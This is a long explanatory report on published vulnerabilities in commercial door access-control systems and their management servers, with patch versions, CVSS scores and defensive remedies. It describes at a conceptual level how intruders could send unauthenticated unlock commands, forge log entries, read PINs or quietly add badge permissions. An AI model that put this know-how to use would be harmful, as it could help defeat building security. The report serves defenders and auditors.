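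Trellix's June post lists CVE-2022-31486, the injection flaw that requires a login, as having no patch, but this went out of date within weeks. In mid-June The Daily Swig reported that Trellix expected a fix within days. Genetec's *Critical vulnerabilities affecting HID Mercury controllers* (2022), dated June 16, already recommends firmware 1.30.3 for the LP boards and 1.29.7 for the EP4502. Honeywell, which writes these versions as 1.303 and 1.297, lists them as fixing the flaw. By late August Trellix was reporting that all eight flaws had patches.

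The first August post still incorrectly counts four flaws that let an attacker run code on the latest firmware without logging in. Its own table supports only two, CVE-2022-31479 and CVE-2022-31481. Of the other two new flaws, one requires a login and the other only restarts the controller.

### Many brands, the same firmware

HID confirmed to Trellix that the flaws affected every OEM partner selling Mercury's LP1501, LP1502, LP2500, LP4502 or EP4502 boards. LenelS2 alone sold them under nine model names, including S2-LP-1502 and LNL-X2220, so the name does not always indicate that a board is Mercury's. According to Honeywell's notice, earlier generations of Mercury controllers were not affected.

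Nobody has published a count of the vulnerable boards. In promotional material in Security World's *Mercury MP Controller Fact Sheet*, HID claims sales of more than five million Mercury controllers, but that figure covers over 30 years of products.

Patches for these boards reach customers through HID's partners. In a statement in My TechDecisions' *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Popular Access Control Panels* (2022), HID said that it had posted new firmware for its partners, who would deploy it through their own sales channels on their own timelines. The partners therefore issued separate notices. Genetec put the firmware on a portal that requires a customer login. In its *Notice Regarding Mercury Security Firmware Vulnerability* (2022), Keri Systems offered it on a downloads page and said that its NXTMSC controller line was not affected. If a small partner published nothing, its customers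 had to work out that another brand's notice also applied to them.

Owners who couldn't update at once could turn off the controller's website instead. All eight flaws were in the website, so turning it off blocks access to all of them. Badges should keep working because the management server uses a different connection. According to Honeywell, a technician who wants the website back has to set a switch on the board itself and log in within five minutes. This is a minor inconvenience for a controller in a locked room that few people visit.

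### Mercury flaws since 2022

The public lists show no newer flaw in a Mercury controller. CVELogic, which compiles CVE records, listed three later flaws in HID products as of July 2026. One was in visitor management software, and two concerned the cards and encoders customers use to configure readers. Radical Notion's *HID Mercury Vulnerabilities*, a similar compilation, still listed eight records for Mercury in June 2026 and no known public exploit for any of them, although Trellix had described its methods in detail.

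Mercury has since changed its products. Its newer MP boards have secure boot, which means the processor starts only software that the maker has signed. This should make it harder for an intruder to leave altered software on a board, or for a researcher to get in through the test contacts, but it doesn't fix a web page that fails to check for a login. The fact sheet also describes a new generation of firmware for the LP and MP boards, first released in November 2023, which Mercury tests with automated tools that look for programming errors. The fact sheet does not mention the EP4502, the model that Trellix bought on eBay.

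Four years without newly published flaws is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the firmware is now sound, because CVE lists contain only the flaws that somebody chose to publish. Mercury had fixed four of these eight flaws without any public record, and those four were listed only because two researchers happened to buy an out-of-date board.

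## Controllers that cannot tell who is giving orders

The Access Manager, a door controller made by dormakaba, has a command that unlocks a door, and by default it carried out that command for any computer on the network that sent it. The code was designed to work this way, whereas researchers could open a door on a VertX or Mercury controller only after making its software do something its programmers never intended.

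Missing authentication is harder to fix than a coding error. HID could have stopped the VertX injection by making one program accept only digits, without changing anything else in the building. But before a controller can authenticate its server, both need credentials, which someone has to install and renew at every door. Some manufacturers have taken shortcuts, such as building the same secret key into every product, and researchers have found those keys.

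### An unlock command from any computer

Stockenreitner and Schober work at the security consultancy SEC Consult, which chose a dormakaba system for its new Vienna office in 2017 and no longer needed it after moving out in 2023. They took the system down and rebuilt it for testing. The installation was complete and included exos 9300, dormakaba's management server software.

Stockenreitner and Schober told a real exos server to release a door once and recorded the message it sent over the network. The message was unencrypted and contained nothing to prove where it came from. When they sent a copy from another computer, the relay clicked again. A sender also has to give the controller's identifier, which shows where the message should go but not who sent it. A stranger can guess the identifier because dormakaba numbers its controllers predictably.

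The interface accepts settings as well as door commands. The official advisory, Stockenreitner and Schober's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Access Manager*, explains that a stranger could unlock doors permanently or for a chosen period. The stranger could also remove a door's dependence on a signal from the alarm system. On the K5, the older hardware generation, anyone could also replace the administrator's password through the interface. The newer K7 stores its password differently, and the same change does not work there.

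An intruder who used this command would probably not set off a "forced open" alarm like the one Trellix's researchers triggered at first, because the Access Manager releases the door through its ordinary software. Stockenreitner and Schober do not report whether the server logged their test openings.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59097 Detail* gives the flaw a CVSS v4 score of 9.3. The score comes from SEC Consult because NVD's own analysts had not assessed the flaw. The entry lists two causes, missing authentication for a critical function and an insecure default. The default was insecure because the available protection was off until owners turned it on.

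According to SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms*, dormakaba said a few thousand customers were potentially affected and stressed that an attacker needs prior access to the customer's network or hardware.

### Why encryption alone would not help

At first dormakaba told the researchers that it could not remove the interface, because many of its other devices and programs relied on it. It then proposed to protect the interface with TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. Stockenreitner and Schober replied that an attacker could connect over TLS and send the same commands.

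When someone visits a bank's website, the bank's computer presents a certificate, a digital document that ties a name to a cryptographic key. The bank's computer also proves that it holds the key. The browser can then confirm that it has reached the bank, and the two computers encrypt what they exchange. The visitor's computer proves nothing about itself, so the bank still has to ask for a password.

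In dormakaba's system, the management server connects to the controller. Ordinary TLS would let the server confirm that it had reached a genuine controller, and would prevent anyone on the network from reading the settings or altering a command on the way. But the controller still could not verify who had connected, so it could accept commands from an attacker.

### What mutual TLS adds

Mutual TLS (mTLS) makes the server and the controller prove their identities to each other. The owner sets up a certificate authority, a service that signs a certificate for the server and for each controller. Each device has a private key, which it never sends over the network. When the server connects to a controller, each checks the authority's signature on the other's certificate. Each also proves that it has the matching private key by signing data that is new for every connection, so a copied certificate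 is useless without the key. If the connecting computer fails either check, the controller ends the connection before accepting any command.

After several rounds of discussion, dormakaba told the researchers that mTLS was already available for the K7 and that its earlier statements had been a miscommunication. Stockenreitner and Schober then tested an installation with mTLS turned on and confirmed that it stopped the original attack.

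According to the public record of the flaw in GCVE (2026), new installations with version 4.4 of exos have certificates enabled by default, but owners of existing installations must configure them by hand. The record describes the default as "HTTPS with self-signed certificates", which is ambiguous because HTTPS usually means ordinary TLS. Owners should therefore ask specifically whether the controllers demand a certificate from the server.

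### Controllers too old for the fix

The K5 runs Windows CE, an old Microsoft operating system for small devices, while the K7 runs Linux. According to dormakaba, the K5 lacks the resources for mTLS. Creating and checking digital signatures takes much more computation than looking up a badge and switching a relay, and a firmware update can't add a faster processor or more memory.

For the K5, the GCVE record recommends IPsec, an older standard that lets two machines authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. The published accounts do not explain why the K5 can run IPsec but not mTLS, and Stockenreitner and Schober do not report testing IPsec. They advise owners to replace K5 controllers as soon as possible. Their advisory lists every K5 firmware version as vulnerable, so updating can't remove the flaw.

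### A valid certificate from the wrong device

In the version that Stockenreitner and Schober tested, the controller checked only that the right authority had signed a certificate. It did not check the name on the certificate, so it could not distinguish the server from any other device with a certificate from the same authority.

Every controller needs such a certificate to communicate with the server, so an attacker who takes over one controller can use its certificate to command every other controller it can reach. According to the advisory, K7 firmware before version BAME 06.00 left certificates and keys unencrypted on a storage chip, where someone with physical access to the board could read them. An attacker could then use the certificate and key from a controller in a visitors' area to open the server room.

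Many companies already run an authority that issues certificates to all their Windows machines. If an installer uses the same authority for the doors, the controllers will accept the certificate on any of those machines, and an intruder who has taken over a receptionist's laptop may be able to unlock the building.

Stockenreitner and Schober recommend a separate certificate authority for the door system. That would exclude the laptop but not another controller. To exclude both, a controller would have to check that the certificate belongs to the management server. This check should be fairly simple, because only the server ought to send the controller commands. dormakaba told the researchers that a future release might improve the validation.

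### Passwords, PINs and storage

The Access Manager had 11 other flaws with CVE identifiers. Some exposed secrets that an intruder could use later, and others gave direct control of the device. The table lists the first firmware version that fixes each one.

| CVE | Flaw | Access needed | Fixed on K5 | Fixed on K7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59098 | A maintenance service broadcasts card numbers and PINs as people enter them | Network | XAMB 04.06.212 | BAME 05.02.156 |
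| CVE-2025-59099 | The web server gives out stored files, including the database | Network | XAMB 04.05.21 | BAME 04.05.16 |
| CVE-2025-59100 | An exported copy of the database can remain available for download | Network | XAMB 04.06.212 | Not listed as affected |
| CVE-2025-59101 | The website identifies a logged-in user only by network address | Network, while a user's login is active | XAMB 04.06.212 | BAME 04.07.268 |
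| CVE-2025-59102 | The database holds passwords and PINs in readable form | A copy of the database | XAMB 04.06.212 | Not listed as affected |
| CVE-2025-59103 | Remote-login accounts can keep weak default passwords | Network | Not listed as affected | BAME 05.01.88 |
| CVE-2025-59104 | The startup program is unlocked and can give root access | Physical | Not listed as affected | BAME 06.00 |
| CVE-2025-59105 | The storage chip is unencrypted | Physical | No fix | BAME 06.00 |
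| CVE-2025-59106 | The web server runs as root | Another flaw that runs code | Accounts differ | BAME 06.00 |
| CVE-2025-59107 | One built-in password decrypts firmware files | A firmware file | No fix | Accounts differ |
| CVE-2025-59108 | The website has a weak default password | Network | No fix | BAME 04.07.268 |

"Accounts differ" marks two places where the researchers' blog post and advisory disagree about which generation is affected.

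CVE-2025-59101 is another failure to identify the sender. Most websites give each visitor a secret token at login, which the browser sends back with every later request. The Access Manager instead stored the network address of anyone who logged in and accepted any later request from that address. On many office networks, a group of computers shares one external address. When one technician in such a group logged in, the Access Manager treated everyone else in the group as logged in too.

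The remote-login flaw on the K7 came from an attempt to avoid shared passwords. A program was supposed to replace the default root password with a random one when the controller first started, but it did so only if the clock showed 2022 or later. If nobody had set the clock, it could read 1970, and the default password stayed in place. Stockenreitner and Schober found controllers in real buildings where this had happened. (The advisory's description has the date condition backwards, but the code printed with it supports the blog post.)

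In years of testing clients' networks, the researchers came across many dormakaba systems that certified companies had installed, and all of them still had the default website password. All used the older hardware, which never forces anyone to change it. K7 controllers with newer firmware require a new password at the first login, so the change doesn't depend on an installer remembering to make it.

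The researchers reported the first flaws in April 2024 and needed several attempts to reach the right people at dormakaba. They published their findings almost 22 months later, on January 26, 2026. In heise's *Access control systems*, a spokesperson said dormakaba had closed the flaws gradually through its standard releases, with field tests at selected customers. HID fixed the VertX flaw much faster, but it only had to repair one program, while dormakaba had to change how its servers and controllers communicate.

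### One encryption key for every iSTAR customer

Johnson Controls sells the iSTAR line of door controllers under its Software House brand. In 2017, David Tomaschik of Google's security team tested a system that split the controller's work between two devices. A smaller module called the IP-ACM sent badge data over a network to the iSTAR Ultra, which checked it against the access list. If the badge was valid, the Ultra sent an unlock message back over the network, and the IP-ACM switched the lock.

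Tomaschik's *CVE-2017-17704 Broken Cryptography in iStar Ultra IP-ACM by Software House* first described the flaw on December 18, 2017. News reports followed in 2018, when he gave a talk at the security conference DEF CON. According to his slides for the talk, *I'm the One Who Doesn't Knock*, he was testing an organization's defenses by acting as an intruder when he found, in an area open to contractors, network cabling that led to the door controllers. Sophos News' *Knock, knock* (2018), citing Forbes, identifies the system as Google's.

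The product's brochure advertised AES-256, a strong and widely used encryption standard. But in the traffic that Tomaschik recorded, the first 36 bytes of every message were identical, which should not happen with properly encrypted messages.

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. In the mode that iSTAR used, the software combines each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, and combines the first block with a starting value. If this value is random for each message, two identical messages look unrelated once encrypted. The iSTAR devices used the same key and starting value every time, so messages that began the same way also began the same way after encryption.

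Tomaschik found the key hard-coded in the controller's firmware, which made it identical in every copy of the product. Anyone who extracted it from one device could read and write messages for other customers' devices. The messages contained no separate proof of who had sent them. The usual remedy is an authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key, but it would have added little here if that key had also been the same in every product.

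The attack was still harder than the one on dormakaba's controllers. The door module started the connection itself, and the messages were numbered, so an attacker couldn't just connect to the module and order it to unlock. Tomaschik had to intercept an existing connection between the two devices. He could then unlock a door without creating a log entry for it, or prevent a legitimate badge from opening the door.

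Tomaschik reported the flaw in July 2017. The next month Software House told him that a fix would work only on new products. It notified customers in early January 2018, after he had published, and added TLS in a second version of the door module that February. In a statement to Sophos News, the company confirmed that the original module did not have enough memory for TLS. Google reportedly protected its offices by separating the door equipment from the rest of its network. Owners of the original module could do the same or replace the hardware.

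Sophos News wrote that the devices sent their hard-coded keys over the network. Tomaschik's account does not support this, since he describes messages encrypted with a key already in the firmware. An attacker who had the key from elsewhere would not have needed to capture it on the target's network.

### Giving each controller its own identity

Tomaschik recommended TLS, but in his talk he warned that it would work only if the devices checked each other's identity properly. Each of the three designs he discussed has a weakness.

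A manufacturer could install a certificate in every device at the factory and have each device trust any other with a certificate from the same manufacturer. An attacker could then gain that trust by buying a device or stealing the key from one. Dormakaba's mutual TLS (mTLS) had a narrower version of this problem. The customer chooses the authority that issues the certificates, so a controller bought secondhand would not normally be trusted, but one that an attacker had taken over in the same building would be.

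Alternatively, the customer could set up a key and certificate on each device. This would keep out devices from elsewhere, but Tomaschik doubted it was feasible on a large scale. A company with a thousand controllers would have to set up each one and replace its certificate before it expired.

In the most automatic design, each device leaves the factory with a hardware key that proves it is genuine. When first connected, it requests a certificate from the customer's certificate authority. This saves labor, but the network must be trustworthy during enrollment because an intruder could interfere. dormakaba told Stockenreitner and Schober that it was working on a built-in authority that would distribute certificates automatically. Their account does not describe how a controller would prove it is genuine when it first connects.

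Tomaschik also pointed out that small devices may have no hostname, the network name that a browser checks against a website's certificate. This helps explain why a manufacturer might check only who issued the certificate. But it is a weak excuse when the controller only needs to recognize one server, which can have a hostname even if the controllers do not.

### The 2025 iSTAR findings

In August 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published six more iSTAR flaws, found by Reid Wightman of Dragos, an industrial security company. All six affect the iSTAR Ultra and Ultra SE, and most also affect the newer G2 models. The table is based on CISA's advisory, *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2*, and gives CVSS version 4 scores.

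| CVE | Flaw | Access needed | Effect | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53695 | Command injection in the controller's website | Network and a login | Root access | 8.7 | Firmware 6.9.3 |
| CVE-2025-53696 | The startup check skips parts of the firmware (Ultra and Ultra SE) | Network and a login | Malicious code can pass the check | 8.7 | Firmware 6.9.3 lowers the risk |
| CVE-2025-53697 | Default root password | Local access with high privileges | Root access | 8.4 | Firmware 6.9.3 fixes G2 models and lowers the risk on others |
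| CVE-2025-53698 | Undocumented maintenance port (Ultra and Ultra SE) | Physical | Root access | 7.0 | No firmware fix |
| CVE-2025-53699 | USB ports accept a keyboard | Physical | Typing works as on a local console | 7.0 | No firmware fix |
| CVE-2025-53700 | The firmware contains a signing key for another product | Local access and a login | Possible harm to other systems | 6.3 | Firmware 6.9.3 fixes G2 models and lowers the risk on others |

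The command injection is a coding error like the ones in VertX and Mercury controllers, but an intruder needs a login to use it. Even an employee's limited account would be enough.

### A firmware check with gaps

A controller must verify where its firmware came from, as well as who sent a command. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the controller uses the matching public key to detect any change. On the iSTAR Ultra and Ultra SE, this check ran at every start but skipped certain portions of the firmware. Malicious code in those portions could survive a restart, and the controller would still start normally.

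Leaving part of the firmware unchecked makes the injection flaw worse. An administrator who suspects an intruder may restart a controller to clear its memory, but that doesn't remove code stored in the unchecked part. The Mercury controllers failed differently because the program that read the signature was itself open to attack. A reliable firmware check has to cover everything the controller runs, and the code that performs it has to handle malicious files safely.

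Johnson Controls says only that version 6.9.3 reduces the risk from the incomplete check. It recommends that customers consider newer control units. The advisory does not list the G2 models as affected by this flaw.

The two flaws that require physical access have no firmware fix. The USB ports normally connect the circuit board that reads badges and switches the relays, but the controller also accepts input from a keyboard plugged into one of them. The default root password adds to the danger because it could let an attacker log in with that keyboard. On older firmware, the maintenance port gave root access directly. From version 6.8.1 on, the controller turns this port off after startup, but someone at the board may be able to turn it back on. The main protection against both flaws is to install the iSTAR Ultra in a restricted area, which Johnson Controls' installation manual already requires.

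### A signing key for video recorders

In CVE-2025-53700, the iSTAR firmware contained the software signing key for a different product, Tyco network video recorders, which store footage from security cameras. A maker normally guards such a key closely, because recorders use signatures to tell its genuine software from forgeries. Someone who extracted the key from a door controller might be able to sign false software for the recorders. The advisory does not say whether recorders in use still accept signatures made with this key.

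This flaw scores 8.8 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the same as the command injection, but 6.3 under version 4, the lowest of the six. In version 4, harm to the faulty device is rated separately from harm to other systems, and this flaw is rated as causing no harm to the controller and high harm to other systems. An owner who looks only at the 6.3 could miss that a flaw in the door system may threaten the cameras, which might otherwise provide independent evidence of a break-in.

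According to CISA, Johnson Controls released firmware 6.9.3 in 2024, the year before the advisory, so owners who had kept their controllers up to date already had its protections. Johnson Controls' *Product Security Advisory* (2025), dated August 13, nevertheless calls the flaws "previously undiscovered".

### The December 2025 follow-up

The company published another command injection flaw in December 2025. According to GCVE (2025), CVE-2025-43873 lets a logged-in user modify the firmware and gain full access to the controller. Wightman reported this flaw too, according to the same record. Its effect is much the same as the August flaw's, but the fix is different. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-43873 (GCVE-0-2025-43873)*, another copy of the record, recommends version 6.9.7.CU01 or later for the Ultra, Ultra SE and Ultra LT. For the G2 models, 6.9.3 is enough.

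MITRE's *CVE-2025-43875* and *CVE-2025-43876* describe two more command injection flaws and also list 6.9.7.CU01 as the update for the Ultra and Ultra SE. A separate December advisory, CISA's *ICSA-25-345-01* (2025), covers these flaws and lists energy, transportation and government facilities among the places that use the controllers.

An iSTAR Ultra updated to 6.9.3 on the August advice would therefore still have been vulnerable in December. Some security databases obscure this. Exploit Intel (2025), a site that compiles CVE records, lists all the affected models together and marks only versions below 6.9.3 as vulnerable to CVE-2025-43873. Readers of that entry could wrongly conclude that an Ultra running 6.9.3 needed no further update.

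## Flaws in management software and the altering of access lists

A fully updated iSTAR controller still admits anyone the management server puts on its access list. An intruder who controls the server can therefore decide who is authorized across a whole site. Mutual TLS does not prevent this, because the false settings come from the genuine server.

C-CURE 9000, the management software for iSTAR controllers, is a Windows application with a database, a web front end and network services, according to Trout's *The Access-Control System That Needs Access Control*, an article by a company that sells network protection. The software therefore has the same kinds of flaws as other business software, and an intruder can exploit them without knowing about relays or circuit boards.

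### A brief unlock and an added badge

Norfield Labs, a fictional company, has 900 badge holders and 60 doors, with four doors on each of its 15 controllers. Only 14 people may enter the server room. Anyone walking there from the street passes through four locked doors.

In the first break-in, an intruder at a keyboard unlocks the lobby door for five seconds at 2:10 a.m., and an accomplice waiting outside walks in. They repeat this at the next three doors and have to coordinate each time. If they want to come back next week, they have to do it all again.

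In the second case, the intruder adds a contractor called J. Marsh to the server's access list one afternoon, with permission for all 60 doors and no end date. The server sends the new badge to all 15 controllers. The accomplice can then walk to the server room on any night without anyone at a keyboard.

| | Brief unlock | Badge added on the server |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Five seconds | Until someone removes the badge |
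| Doors covered | One per command | All 60 |
| Alarm | "Forced open", if the intruder bypasses the ordinary software and doesn't suppress the alarm | None |
| What the log shows | An opening without a badge, or nothing if the intruder hides it | Four ordinary entries per visit |
| How an auditor could find it | Compare door openings with badge reads and camera footage | Compare badges and permissions with personnel records and old backups |

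An auditor could find J. Marsh fairly easily, because the server now lists 901 active badges and the personnel and contractor records account for only 900. A more careful intruder would instead give a real cleaner's badge permission for the server room. The server would still list 900 badges, all belonging to real people. To find the change, the auditor would have to check access door by door and notice that 15 people can enter the server room when only 14 are approved.

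Management software commonly logs changes, and the log should show who added a permission and when. But an intruder with full control of the server may be able to alter the log too. 1898 & Co.'s *Johnson Controls CEM AC2000*, a security consultancy's analysis, lists suppressed and backdated audit records among the likely results of a takeover of one such server, along with lasting badge access and disabled door alarms. This is the consultancy's judgment, and it reports no test, but it still gives auditors good reason to rely on evidence stored elsewhere, such as last month's backup or a copy of the log on another machine.

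An intruder who adds a badge to the access list still needs a card that the reader will accept. Such a card is easy to make if the site uses fixed-number cards, and much harder if its cards answer a cryptographic challenge. A contractor who already has a working badge needs only more permissions for it.

An intruder who controls a server could presumably add a schedule that unlocks a door for everyone from 2:00 to 2:15 every night. Such a schedule lasts as long as an added badge and needs no card. An auditor who checked only badges would miss it.

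Even after someone removes the false badge from the server, J. Marsh could still open the four doors on any offline controller until it reconnects.

### How far the published tests went

No published account of the management servers discussed here describes a researcher adding a badge or a permission. The evidence for these servers comes from tests that stopped before that point and from official descriptions of what a flaw allows. The clearest public example of a changed access list involves a controller. A tool that Antoniewicz published in 2011 could alter the badge records of one VertX model.

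| Product | Where the attacker starts | What the published evidence shows | Changing the access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| dormakaba exos 9300 | On the network without a login, for the most serious flaws | False log entries, readable PINs and a false door status, all in tests | Possible through the database |
| Johnson Controls C-CURE 9000 | On the same local network, without a login | A description of code running on the server | Possible with control of the server |
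| Armatura One | On the network, without a login | A description of code running on the server | Possible with control of the server |
| Johnson Controls CEM AC2000 | Logged in to the server with a standard account | A description of how the account gains more power | Possible with control of the server |
| Ubiquiti UniFi OS Server | Able to reach the console, without a login | Root access in a test | Possible where the console also manages doors |

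"Possible" is a reasonable inference in all five cases, since this software is ordinarily used to change the list. But the attacker would still have to learn how the product stores permissions and sends changes to the controllers. A server's database could delay an attacker for a while, as the relay delayed Trellix's researchers.

### False reports to exos 9300

The dormakaba controllers carried out commands from any computer on the network. Their management server, exos 9300, had the reverse problem, because it accepted reports about doors and badges from any computer. Stockenreitner and Schober, in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, describe seven flaws in the server:

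| CVE | Flaw | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59090 | An interface for badge events requires no login | Network | Create log entries; read PINs and permissions |
| CVE-2025-59091 | Four built-in accounts have fixed passwords | Network | Open doors; send status reports |
| CVE-2025-59092 | A status service requires no login | Network | Show a false door status |
| CVE-2025-59093 | The database password is predictable | An ordinary account on the server | Read most of the database and change much of it |
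| CVE-2025-59094 | A settings program can schedule any other program | Use of the settings program | Full control of the server |
| CVE-2025-59095 | The same key encrypts PINs in every installation | A copy of the stored PINs | Read the PINs |
| CVE-2025-59096 | An extended administrator mode has a weak default password | Use of the administration program | Extra administrative functions |

All versions before 4.4.1 are vulnerable. The advisory lists no workaround and tells owners to ask their dormakaba partner whether the update requires any manual steps.

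#### Forged log entries

Stockenreitner and Schober used the first flaw to create a log entry for a badge that nobody had presented. A sender could choose the badge, reader and time, and whether the log showed a card, a PIN or a fingerprint. The server did not check whether the event had happened, and it accepted entries dated in the past or the future.

An intruder could use a forged entry to fill the kind of gap that Trellix's attack left in the log. After opening the server room by command, the intruder could add a record of an employee entering at that moment. The record would match the door opening and lead an investigator to suspect an innocent employee. The same flaw could be used to give someone a false alibi or to hide one real entry among hundreds of invented ones.

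Investigators can detect a forged entry by comparing it with other records. An entry created on the server should have no match in the controller's own memory, if the controller has not yet overwritten its events from that time. The employee's badge may also be recorded in another building two minutes later. Camera footage is probably the best check, provided the cameras do not depend on the same server.

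#### PINs and permissions

The same interface also returned a given card number's PIN, the readers that would accept the card and the schedule that applied at each reader. A sender who knew no card numbers could use the replies to find out which ones existed.

Sites add a PIN so that a stolen badge alone won't open an important door. On a vulnerable exos server, a thief with access to the network could look up the PIN for the stolen badge. An intruder could also first identify a card that opens the server room, then try to steal or copy it.

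The server encrypted the PINs in its database, but every customer's copy used the same built-in key, as on the iSTAR devices that Tomaschik tested.

#### Door commands and false status

The four built-in accounts belong to a service that passes door information between the server and the controllers. Their passwords were the same in every copy of the product, and anyone who logged in with them could send and receive status reports and send commands to open any door. *CVE-2025-59091 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and classifies it as a use of hard-coded credentials.

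Mutual TLS between the server and the controllers would probably not have stopped these commands. The attacker logs in to a service on the server, which passes the commands to the controllers over its ordinary trusted connection.

Stockenreitner and Schober sent a false report to the status service, and the exos screen showed a door as released and open although it was still locked. The next report corrected the display, but an intruder could repeat the false one as often as necessary. A guard who relied on the screen could go to the wrong end of a building.

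#### The database password

Exos generated a different database password for each installation, which was a better design than using one password for all customers. But anyone with an ordinary account on the server could work out the password from information available there. That password gave access to a database account that could read most tables and add or change records in many.

Of the exos findings, this is the closest to a changed access list. The advisory does not say whether the tables that can be changed include those with door permissions, and it describes no test of this. A change in the database would also not open any doors until the server sent it to the controllers. A successful change could be hard to trace, because an intruder who writes directly to the database bypasses the screens administrators normally use, and perhaps also the software that records who made each change.

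### Deserialization in C-CURE 9000 and Armatura One

On July 23, 2026, CISA (2026) announced an advisory on C-CURE 9000 and on victor, Johnson Controls' video management software. The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-21655, lets someone without a login run code on the server. CraftedSignal's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Johnson Controls C-CURE 9000 and victor* (2026), a summary by a threat-monitoring service, adds that the attacker's code runs with elevated privileges and may reach the connected workstations.

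The cause is unsafe deserialization. A running program keeps its data as objects, which are bundles of related values with a type. An operator's session, for example, might be one object containing a name, a workstation and a list of permitted screens. To send the object to another computer, the program converts it into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. The receiving program rebuilds the object from those bytes, which is called deserialization.

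In some formats, the bytes also specify which type of object to build. This lets programmers use one piece of code to receive many kinds of message. However, building some types of object can trigger actions, such as opening a file or starting a program. If the receiver builds whatever the bytes describe, a sender can specify a combination of objects that together run a command of the sender's choice. The command runs before the receiver detects that the data is not an operator's session.

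Unsafe deserialization, like command injection, turns data into instructions, but it needs a different remedy. The danger lies in the object types, so checking individual values for forbidden characters doesn't help. A safer program accepts only a short list of expected types or uses a format that can carry only plain values. Requiring a login before deserialization would also block unauthenticated users.

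#### Which C-CURE versions are vulnerable

The published version numbers conflict, and relying on the earlier ones could leave a vulnerable server in place. The first version of the CVE record listed only victor, from version 2.9 up to but not including 3.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21655* (2026), a copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, still shows that listing. A corrected record lists victor before 8.0, C-CURE 9000 before 3.2 and victor Application Server before 4.1. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-21655* (2026), the Croatian copy, dates its last important change to August 6.

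CISA also updated its advisory. *CVE-2026-21655*, a Czech page on viry.cz that reproduces the agency's summary, lists C-CURE 9000 up to 3.10.1, victor Application Server up to 4.10 and victor up to 7.0.

The "3.2" in the CVE record must mean C-CURE 3.20. Johnson Controls writes the second part of its version numbers with two digits, and a sales bulletin from Johnson Controls (2026) listed 3.10.1 as available in March, four months before the disclosure. CraftedSignal and Trout both give 3.20 as the fixed version. Software makers usually treat the parts of a version number as whole numbers, so that 3.10 comes after 3.2. An administrator with C-CURE 3.10.1 who read the CVE record this way would wrongly conclude that the server was safe.

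CISA lists version 4.10 of victor Application Server as vulnerable, but the range "before 4.1" would exclude it. Owners should therefore go by CISA's range and update to 4.20, the fixed release. For victor itself, the fix is version 8.0.

#### The attacker's position

CISA's summary refers to an attacker "with network access", which could mean anyone who can send the server a message. *CVE-2026-21655* (2026), Intruder's copy of the CVE record, includes the detailed score, which narrows this to an attacker on an adjacent network who needs no account and no help from a user. In practice, that means a computer on the same local network as the server, such as an infected office machine in a building that has not put the server on a separate network. The record scores the flaw 8.7 under CVSS version 4, while CISA's summary gives a maximum of 9.6 under version 3.

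CISA had reported no attacks using the flaw when Trout wrote its article. Trout treats a second flaw, which lets an outsider make the server send requests to other machines, as part of CVE-2026-21655, but CISA lists it separately as CVE-2026-21653. CraftedSignal places this second flaw in victor's web application. A third flaw, CVE-2026-34496, lets users with few privileges open restricted pages in that application, including logs and user settings. An intruder who can read the logs can check how much of a break-in they recorded.

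#### An old flaw inside a newer product

Armatura One, a competing platform for managing doors and identities, had a deserialization flaw with a different origin. In *Armatura Fixes Armatura One*, gHale (2026) reports that the product contains a copy of Apache ActiveMQ, a widely used program that passes messages between other programs, and that this copy was vulnerable to CVE-2023-46604, which received its number three years earlier. The copy of ActiveMQ rebuilt objects from a message before checking whether the sender had logged in, and other computers on the network could connect to it by default.

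The ActiveMQ flaw in Armatura One scores 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and can give an attacker the highest privileges on the server. An owner who followed security news in 2023 could have read about ActiveMQ and done nothing, because users can't see which message program a door-management product contains. Criminals had already used the flaw in ransomware attacks on other ActiveMQ systems, though CISA knew of none against Armatura One.

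The article lists versions "up to" 4.7.2 as affected but also names 4.7.2 as the update. Its upgrade instructions are for moving from 4.7.1 or earlier to 4.7.2, so 4.7.2 is the fixed version. Owners of the American edition need 4.6.1.

### Starting from an ordinary account

CEM AC2000, another Johnson Controls management server, handles badges, alarms and door controllers for the company's CEM Systems line. To exploit its 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-21661, an attacker must already have a standard user account on the computer that runs the software, according to CISA's *ICSA-26-125-05* (2026). Tom Hulme of the security company CSACyber reported the flaw.

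Windows programs load part of their code from separate files called libraries. If a program specifies a library only by name, Windows searches several folders in order and loads the first match. On a vulnerable AC2000 server, a standard user could exploit this to make the software load a false library. Its code would run with the software's privileges, which 1898 & Co. say are typically those of an administrator.

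Johnson Controls fixed the flaw in Release 10 of version 12.0, Release 9 of version 11.0 and Release 3 of version 10.6. CISA and 1898 & Co. both list these releases. An owner has to check the release as well as the version, because a server running version 12.0 may or may not have the fix.

The attack requires a standard account on the server, which lowers the risk, but how much depends on who uses the server. 1898 & Co. point out that IT staff, building managers and security staff often share these machines. Each may have a good reason to hold an account, and an intruder who steals any one of their passwords has the access needed for the attack.

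C-CURE 9000 had two flaws of this kind in 2024. CISA's *Johnson Controls Software House C●CURE 9000 (Update B)* describes a folder of programs that ordinary users could change, on servers running version 2.80 or earlier with certain optional web components. The advisory's heading lists the flaw as remotely exploitable, but the detailed score is based on local access and an account, which fits the description better. CISA's *Johnson Controls Software House C-CURE 9000* describes the other flaw, in which version 3.00.2 wrote login credentials for the application to a log file.

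Armatura One's backup routine wrote the password of the most powerful database account to a log, and its message program wrote other passwords to a second log. The installer also gave that database account the same initial password at every site. To use any of these passwords, an attacker needs access to the server or to copied files, such as logs that a customer has sent to technical support.

An administrator's stolen password may be the easiest way to alter an access list. The intruder can log in, open the usual screen and add a badge without knowing anything about the database. The software then records the change under the administrator's name. An auditor would find the entry but would have to ask the administrator whether they had made it.

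#### Scores that leave out the doors

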